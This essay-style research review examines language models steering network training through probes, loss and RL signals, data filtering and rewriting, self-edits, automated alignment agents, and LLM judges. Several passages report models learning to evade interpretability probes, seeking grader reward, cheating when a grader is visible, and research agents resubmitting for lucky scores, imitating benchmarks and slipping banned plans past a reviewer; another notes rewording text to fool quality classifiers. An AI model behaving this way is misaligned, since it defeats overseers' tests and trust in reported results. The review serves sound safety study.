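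The critics are clearly right about projection, and Goodfire agrees with them. Their argument is weaker where the network can do well in some harmless way. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. In these cases, an intervention only has to make the unwanted way harder than the harmless one. A model rewarded for correct maths answers can give them in plain English, but a model trained to predict pirate text has to learn pirate speech to do well.

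The essay also argues that training against one frozen probe may leave the information readable by a new probe. Retraining the probe every hundred steps is riskier, because it removes one readable form of the information after another until none may be left. A critic in the comments replies that developers still need a detector that played no part in training. Without one, they can't tell whether the bad behaviour has gone or has only become invisible.

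Goodfire suggests using lightweight tools during training and different, more thorough tools for the final test. It concedes that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together. McGrath said in March that nobody should use these methods on frontier models yet. He first wanted auditing games, in which investigators try to find problems in a model, to show that the methods hadn't made problems harder to find.

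The evidence so far is mixed on whether training with a probe teaches a model to evade it. In Goodfire's experiment with false claims, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy, but training lasted only 360 steps. McGrath also describes work by the research organization FAR.AI in which some setups taught models to evade a probe. Models learned to do this quickly when the gradient passed through the probe itself, because that gradient gives the direction of change that fools the probe.

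A probe's scores can also drift when nobody trains against it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe before reinforcement learning to detect whether a model has enough information to derive an answer, then left the probe unchanged. In ten runs that ended badly, the probe still ranked a solvable problem above an unsolvable one 92% to 99% of the time, but its scores had shifted so far that the average unsolvable problem scored above the original cutoff for "solvable". A fair test of Goodfire's approach has to account for this drift.

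Hiding some of the labels would help separate the two views. Researchers could take data that teaches both flattery and a useful task, find as many flattery features as possible, and reveal only half of them to the system that selects parts of the gradient. They would train one copy of a model normally, one with a penalty on the revealed features, and one with selection, until all three were equally good at the useful task. A fourth copy, trained on similar data without flattery, would show how much the tools drift by themselves.

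If the critics are right, the hidden features will grow stronger under selection than in normal training, and the model will still flatter people in situations the researchers didn't test during training. If the defenders are right, the hidden features will stay weak too, and a tool not used in training will still detect any remaining flattery.

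## Why simple loss signals have been enough

The fourth premise is that labs have had little need for a language model to direct updates, even if one could, because gradient descent on simple signals already produces very capable models. However, a network can reach a low loss or a high reward without learning what its developers intended.

### What one token teaches

Pretraining on text uses a cross-entropy loss. If a model assigns probability 0.25 to the actual next token, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. An average loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{1.39} \approx 4$.

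Behind this one number is a detailed correction. The network's last layer gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient with respect to the scores is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{for the token that came next,} \\ p_i & \text{for every other token.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the next word is "Paris", and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and "London" 0.6. The update pushes the score for "Paris" up with a strength of 0.75 and the score for "London" down with a strength of 0.6. The other tokens share the remaining downward push of 0.15. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in the text yields 100,000 corrections, and one batch can contain tens of millions of positions.

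Computing the prediction loss doesn't require a judge, because the text contains the right answers. A lab also doesn't have to decide in advance what the model should learn. Learning arithmetic helps a model predict the next line of a calculation, and learning to follow a plot helps it predict the end of a detective story, so the same loss encourages both.

### How loss falls with scale

Labs also like cross-entropy because they can forecast it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers increase model size, data and computation. Researchers at DeepMind fitted a widely used version in 2022:

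$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the third by about 18%. A lab can fit this curve to small training runs and estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. The experiments with reactive optimizers and weight editing have not produced a comparable way to forecast results.

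Cross-entropy is still OpenAI's main measure of progress in pretraining. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for the loss on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

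The decline in loss has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though AI has helped design its newest models. Part of the change could also come from the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely.

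Scaling laws forecast the loss but not the abilities that accompany it. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A lab that trains on cross-entropy can be fairly sure of getting a better predictor, but it finds out what else the model can do only after training.

### One score for a whole attempt

Much of the recent progress came from a far sparser signal. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December by comparing pretraining losses with Anthropic's internal capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

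| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 does but scores 12 points lower. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Lorica attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

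In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single score. GRPO turns the scores for several attempts at one question into a correction called the advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$A_i = r_i - \text{average of all the } r \text{ in the group},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, including any sound steps before the mistake. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that solves a problem 1% of the time, that happens in about 92% of groups.

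*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls learning from pass-or-fail scores "unreasonably uninformative". Such a score carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when half of the attempts succeed. At a 1% success rate, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. For a model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 11,000 bits of surprise. Much of that surprise is useless, such as an author's choice between two synonyms, but the gap is still enormous.

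Training on such scores still works. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO for up to five hours on four GPUs. Qwen3-8B improved from 41.2% to 74.5% on undergraduate chemistry questions, and Olmo3-7B-Instruct from 36.7% to 75.0% on materials science questions.

Simple loss signals have been enough partly because the model already has most of the abilities it needs. *Select and Improve* (2026) separates two effects of this kind of training. The model learns which of its existing ways of reasoning suits each problem, and this raises scores quickly. It also gets better at carrying out each of them. In the paper's experiments, training on easy problems produced only the first effect, while training on harder problems produced both. Choosing among a few existing strategies takes very little information, so a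 simple loss signal can supply it.

The useful part of the weight change is also simple. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training algorithms, and found that keeping only the strongest direction of the weight change recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This fits TinyLoRA's success with 13 trainable numbers, which hold 208 bits. A training run with 100,000 scored attempts can supply many times that much information, even if most scores carry far less than one bit.

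These results don't help with a problem the model never solves, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

### What a critique adds

A judgement loses most of its content when it becomes a number. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes. The error message might show a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it, which is enough for a programmer to find the mistake, but the reward is just 0. A program that solved the wrong problem would also get 0, although it would need a different correction.

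Scoring each step separately would preserve some of the detail, but it's hard to know partway through whether an answer is on the right track. *RAPID* (2025) gives this as a reason step-by-step rewards may not help. *IAPO* (2026) estimates how much each token contributes to reaching the right answer and uses this to train models to reason correctly in fewer words.

Hübotter and colleagues found a way to turn the critique itself into corrections for separate tokens. After the model has written an answer, their method, SDPO, puts the feedback into the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token it wrote. The advantage of a token $y_t$ is

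$$A_t = \ln \frac{p(y_t \text{ with the feedback in the prompt})}{p(y_t \text{ without it})}.$$

In one example, the task was to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, and Qwen3-8B wrote code whose range ended at $n+1$, so the list included $n$. The feedback was "Don't include n." If reading this lowered the model's probability for the "+1" from 0.9 to 0.1, that token would get an advantage of about −2.2. Tokens that the feedback didn't affect would get about zero, whereas GRPO would have given every token in the program the same penalty.

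On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy with Qwen3-8B, against 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final result. SDPO adds little computation because the model only processes its existing answer again instead of generating a new one.

SDPO also helped on tasks that provided no written feedback, where it used a successful attempt at the same question as feedback for failed ones. It averaged 70.2% accuracy on the science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology with both models. SDPO's advantage also grew with model size, probably because larger models are better at working out from feedback where they went wrong.

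Song and colleagues have the model answer a question, get a critique and try again. Training then makes the improved answer more likely as a response to the original question, with no critique in the prompt. Simply rewarding both attempts had improved the second answers but barely changed the first, the ones users see.

The size of the advantage depends on which answers the revised ones are compared with. Suppose a quarter of the first answers are right, and all of the revised ones are. GRPO would compare the revised answers with each other, giving them all an advantage of zero. Comparing them with the first answers gives each of them +0.75, so the model can learn from the revisions. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the critique. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

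A language model can write the critiques for such methods. *MulFeRL* (2026) used GPT-4o for this when it ran SDPO as a comparison. The critiques affect the correction for each token, so they give the language model much finer control than a score would, though the control is still indirect.

These methods are easy to confuse with "textual gradients", which use a language model's criticism to rewrite a prompt without changing any weights. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes that such criticism behaves like a gradient.

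### Reading a passage and training on it

A model can also learn less from training on ordinary text than from having it in the prompt. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025), Llama 3.2 1B answered 87.7% of questions correctly with the relevant passage in its prompt. After one gradient step on the passage, and without it in the prompt, the model answered only 47.3% correctly.

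They tried to close this gap by training the model to learn better from a single step. For each passage $c$, an inner update computes

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(c).$$

An outer training loop then adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ so that a model with the weights $\theta'$ answers questions as the original model would with the passage in its context. The targets are the original model's own answers, so the method needs no labels. A version that used the correct answers as targets gave nearly the same results, and the figures below come from that version.

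| How the model gets the passage | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | 87.7% |
| One ordinary gradient step | 47.3% |
| One step after the special training | 58.6% |
| One LoRA step after the special training | 72.0% |

The LoRA version closed about 60% of the gap, so gradient descent can extract much more from a passage than it normally does. But the special training transferred poorly. Training on Wikipedia text barely helped with these questions (47.8%), and a model trained to learn from one passage at a time scored 39.6% when it had to learn from 16 together, below the untrained model's 42.6%.

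This inefficiency matters less in pretraining, where there is so much text that a fact one step fails to teach will often appear again. It matters more when a company wants a model to learn from a single new document. In that case, a language model that reads the document and decides what should change could have a real advantage over the plain loss.

### The same reward for different lessons

The strongest objection to the premise is that a low loss doesn't determine what a network has learned. The small network with an added parameter, $p = abx + c$, shows this. Its one training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 5. The network predicts 5, with zero loss, if $ab = 2.5$ and $c = 0$, but also if $ab = 1$ and $c = 3$. For an input of 10, the first version predicts 25 and the second predicts 13, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either.

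Reinforcement learning has a more worrying version of this problem. A model might do a task well because it does what its developers want, or because it does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act alike and get the same scores, so their scores can't be used to distinguish them during training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could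 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended mostly on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, training it to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

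The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find it. This was a course project on a single model family, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to develop.

When a model learns to cheat on graded tasks, the habit can be hard to see in ordinary use. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal version on requests unrelated to grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do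 things it had otherwise refused.

Developers have reduced open cheating. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other companies' models exceeded 10%. Low rates are progress, but they can't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval will also stop cheating once it predicts that graders will punish it.

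### Which habits spread in training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. Suppose 40% of a chat model's answers open with praise, and users give a thumbs-up to 75% of those answers and 50% of the others. If training made each kind of answer as common in the next round as its share of the thumbs-ups, the share opening with praise would rise to $0.30/0.60$, or 50%.

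The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes such changes in general:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

$z$ is the trait (1 for an answer with praise, 0 for one without), $w$ is the reward, and a bar means an average. The first term measures selection and is $0.06/0.60 = 0.10$ in the example, which accounts for the whole rise of 10 points. The second term measures changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next, and is zero here.

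*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation on features inside a language model during GRPO training on school math problems. The researchers measured features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so training couldn't change how those features responded to a given text. Any change in their average strength had to come from selection. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would strengthen or weaken, and the equation tracked the changes accurately. A feature can therefore grow stronger merely because it tends to occur in correct answers.

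In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a broader framework for measuring these pressures and tested it on different reinforcement-learning setups. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets ten chances to earn reward. Working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts, so this habit may become dominant even if it starts out rare. In the toy model, with enough variety, reward-seeking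 could emerge however rare it was at first. This is a problem for developers because adding more varied tasks is also the usual way to make a model's skills general.

Whether simple loss signals are enough depends on the goal, and they have been enough for improving capability. A lab can improve a model's mathematics or programming by continuing to lower the loss and reward correct answers. Methods such as SDPO extract more training signal from each attempt, but gradient descent still computes the update.

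Simple signals are less dependable for intended behaviour, though good pretraining may help. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that larger models are more aware that they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

Richer feedback alone doesn't correct a reward-seeking model. A written critique gives the model more information about what its judge rewards, which it could use to please the judge more precisely. To correct such a model, a lab needs something that differs between seeking reward and having the intended motive, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour when it believes no one is grading it. Choosing where gradients go may help with some of these failures. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing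 It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced cheating by small models.

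## Language models in data curation

A language model can also change what a network learns by choosing or writing the network's training text. Labs have had language models do this on a large scale since at least 2024. This approach avoids most of the obstacles to direct control, because the language model works with text it can read and backpropagation computes the parameter changes. But nobody can tell from the text alone exactly what a network will learn from it.

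### Grading a sample of the web

An early public example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from the company Hugging Face. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with 15 trillion tokens of web text. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 randomly chosen pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

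The researchers then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. An existing small network turned each page into a list of numbers $e$, and they fitted a simple formula to it:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot e + c.$$

The researchers used 410,000 of Llama's grades to find $w$ and $c$, and the other 50,000 to check the result. The classifier then scored every page in the 15-trillion-token dataset. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 after rounding left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

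Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Training was otherwise the same, so the improvement came from giving gradient descent different text.

The filter also favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on filtered text was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting Reddit and Twitter posts. It also seemed better at predicting code, although the researchers had asked Llama to look for school-level knowledge.

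### The cost of grading every page

Llama could have graded every page, but that would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The estimates for Llama below assume two operations per parameter per token, 1,000 tokens per page and 250 trillion operations per second on each H100 GPU, and exclude the tokens it generates. Penedo and colleagues report the figure for the classifier.

| Method | Tokens read | H100 hours |
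|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B grades every page | 15 trillion | about 2.3 million |
| Llama 3 70B grades the sample | 460 million | about 70 |
| The classifier scores every page | 15 trillion | 6,000 |

Having Llama grade everything would have taken about 1.6 times as much computation as pretraining Trinity Large, and almost 400 times as much as grading a sample and running a classifier. A newer model with 3 billion active parameters could grade everything in about 100,000 hours, still far more than the classifier needed. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which describes a medical text collection, still calls grading a full corpus with a large model "prohibitively expensive".

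Finding out which text makes good training data takes more compute than scoring it. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to test their choices for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which took about 80,000 H100 hours, 13 times as many as running the classifier. They needed these tests because they couldn't predict the effect of a filter by looking at the pages it kept.

### Newer filters and their mistakes

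Keeping only a small part of the web becomes a problem in long training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another heavily filtered dataset, discard about 90% of their data. They built NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset by combining several classifiers, relying less on simple rules, and having language models rewrite some of the pages.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports NVIDIA's tests of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Training on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC gave an average score of 60.1 on ten tasks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. The gap between these datasets is larger than the gain from the new network design that the paper introduces.

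Other developers have changed how they collect grades. For *Youtu-LLM* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 labelled pages in batches, and the developers accepted a batch only if more than 95% of its labels matched human ones. In a small test, training on 80 billion selected tokens gave better results than training on 100 billion unselected ones, with half as many training steps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that a filter based on a language model's grades beat random selection on eight tasks. *propella-1* (2026) introduces labels for many properties of a page, such as safety and geographic relevance, instead of a single quality score.

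A classifier also learns the biases of the model that graded its examples. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages went from failing to passing. Someone could use the same method to get propaganda into training data.

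The researchers traced part of the bias to the large model, Llama 3.1 70B. Three people graded each of 100 pages by the criteria given to the model, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

Developers may notice such mistakes too late. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had already started training the model when it found that its classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, including advertisements and everyday conversations.

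Filtering also discards text that a large enough model could learn from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of it. They trained models on each, repeating the data many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version. Models of that size even benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled. The researchers suggest that these pages helped because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

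None of the five filters used a language model's grades, so the result may not apply fully to filters that do, such as FineWeb-Edu's. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could become a better choice than filtered text at about $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 750,000 times the computation used to pretrain Trinity Large, so developers still have good reason to filter.

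### Rewriting web pages

A language model can also rewrite pages so that a model trained on them learns more. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of doing this. For each method, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from rewritten pages and half from original pages in the best-graded part of FineWeb.

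| Training text | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |

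The maths format scored 1.54 points above DCLM, the best existing dataset tested. Only one of eight older rewriting instructions, the one for varied questions and answers, clearly beat DCLM. The benchmarks consist largely of questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the question format.

The size of the rewriting model mattered surprisingly little. Training on maths problems written by Gemma 3 1B gave a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for problems written by the 27-billion-parameter version. Someone comparing the two sets would probably have chosen the larger model's, and the researchers could only find out which worked better by training on both.

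This method takes little compute when a small model does the rewriting. A 1-billion-parameter model uses about 2 billion operations to write a token, while training Trinity Large on that token would take about 78 billion. Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano by applying five rewriting instructions to medium-high-quality pages.

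Rephrased text seems to work best when mixed with ordinary text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text.

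A model trained only on textbook chapters that a language model had written from scratch had a notably higher loss on many kinds of text. Models trained on mixtures that included these chapters showed some signs of model collapse, in which training on model-written text reduces the variety and quality of the next model's output. Kang and colleagues also found that the loss was higher when words common in the test texts were rare or missing in the training data.

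Rewriting text in several ways may help preserve variety. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that using several methods is critical for the gains to continue over trillions of tokens. The quality of the original page matters too. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), rewriting good Portuguese text improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points, but rewriting poor text improved it by only 0.5.

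Rewriting web text for training sometimes makes no difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes three runs that each continued training a model on 10 billion tokens. The first used real web text, the second used questions and answers written from the same pages, and the third used both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439.

### A model that writes its own training examples

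Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found that a model learns much less from one gradient step on a passage than from having the passage in its prompt. SEAL, a system from MIT, tries to reduce this gap by having the model rewrite the passage before training on it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls the model's output a "self-edit", but it consists of training text and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA then changes the weights.

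In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on this list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. It tries five self-edits per passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers. After two rounds, the researchers test the model on new passages.

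| Text used for fine-tuning | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and Qwen's implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and Qwen's implications, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Qwen learned to write training text about as useful as that of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Much of the improvement probably came from writing more, since asking for longer text also worked well.

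In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B chose the training settings and ways of varying the examples for visual puzzles. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, all picked from those the model could solve with the right settings.

In SEAL, the model learns by trial and error which kinds of training text, called self-edits, tend to work. It doesn't need to understand its own weights, which would not fit in its context. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing five self-edits for each of 50 passages, one after another, would take two to three hours. SEAL also has no control over what else fine-tuning changes. As the model learned one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

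*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model. But its system, like SEAL, limits self-edits to data and settings, and a fixed procedure turns them into weight changes.

### An agent that built an alignment dataset

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a language model designed training data for a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had gone through some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment process. Sonnet had to reduce ten of Opus's problems at once, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. It could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

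The researchers measured each attempt with Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a language model grades the result. They rejected any attempt that made one of the ten problems significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on them closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

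Anthropic calls this solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison favors the solution, because the production procedure has to address far more than ten problems. Sonnet's winning score is also the best of more than 50 attempts on the audit where it was trying to raise its score, so luck probably raised the result somewhat. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

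An earlier attempt went much worse. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that agents found a training method that worked very well on small models but gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. In the August experiment, Sonnet 5 tested its ideas directly on the model it was supposed to improve, which may have helped.

In the wider study, training had effects that nobody chose. Agents based on Opus 4.8 worked separately on the same ten problems, using small open models, and could change both the data and the training method. The top method for each problem also improved results on a test that the agents hadn't seen. But the score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the automatic check for lost abilities, which allows for random variation, but drops in all ten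 cases are unlikely to be chance.

A monitor searched 1,601 research runs for cheating, and Chen and colleagues report confirmed cases in 39, or 2.4%. These figures cover the wider study, and there is no separate count for Sonnet's work on Opus. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, but the cases with imitation data show that an agent that designs data needs tests it can't see, because it can otherwise raise its score by imitating the test instead of fixing the problem.

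### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Even a careful reader of training data can miss how it will affect a model. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and other researchers showed this in the paper *Subliminal Learning*. They made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any sequences that broke a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy also came to prefer owls, although the sequences contained only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

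For example, suppose a small network computes $h = ax$ and has two outputs, $p = bh$ for numbers and $q = ch$ for liking owls. With an input of 1 and all three parameters at 1, both outputs are 1. Training a teacher copy to like owls raises $a$ and $c$ to 1.2, so $q$ rises to 1.44. Because both outputs use $a$, the teacher's number output $p$ also rises, to 1.2.

A student copy starts from the original parameters and learns to match only the teacher's number output. The gradient entries for $a$ and $b$ are both $-0.4$, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both parameters to 1.04. The student's owl output also rises to 1.04, although the loss did not include it.

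If the student had started with $c = -1$, the same step would have moved its owl output from $-1$ to $-1.04$, away from the teacher's. Networks with different weights can therefore learn different things from the same numbers, and a language model that checked only the text could not tell what a given network would learn.

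## Language models in evaluation, and how it differs from updating weights

Since nobody can tell from training text alone what a network will learn, developers also have to test what the network does. Language models now do much of this testing. A language-model judge receives a question, an answer and a grading guide, and returns a score, or it compares two answers and picks the better one.

Language models were used as judges in training before they became common as judges in testing. In 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback typically used tens of thousands of human preference labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices. Given two answers to a harmful request, the model chose the better one according to a principle from a short written constitution. These choices were used to train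 a preference model, whose score became the reward. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained only on human labels.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when two very similar answers swapped places, GPT-4 judged them consistently only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 tests on maths questions, some of which it could solve itself. Giving it a reference solution reduced this to 3 of 20.

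### How reliable judges are in 2026

The swapping problem has almost disappeared from recent language models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared seven language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. For the two older judges, swapping the answers changed 21 and 37 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the question did. For the newer ones, the figure was at most 6.

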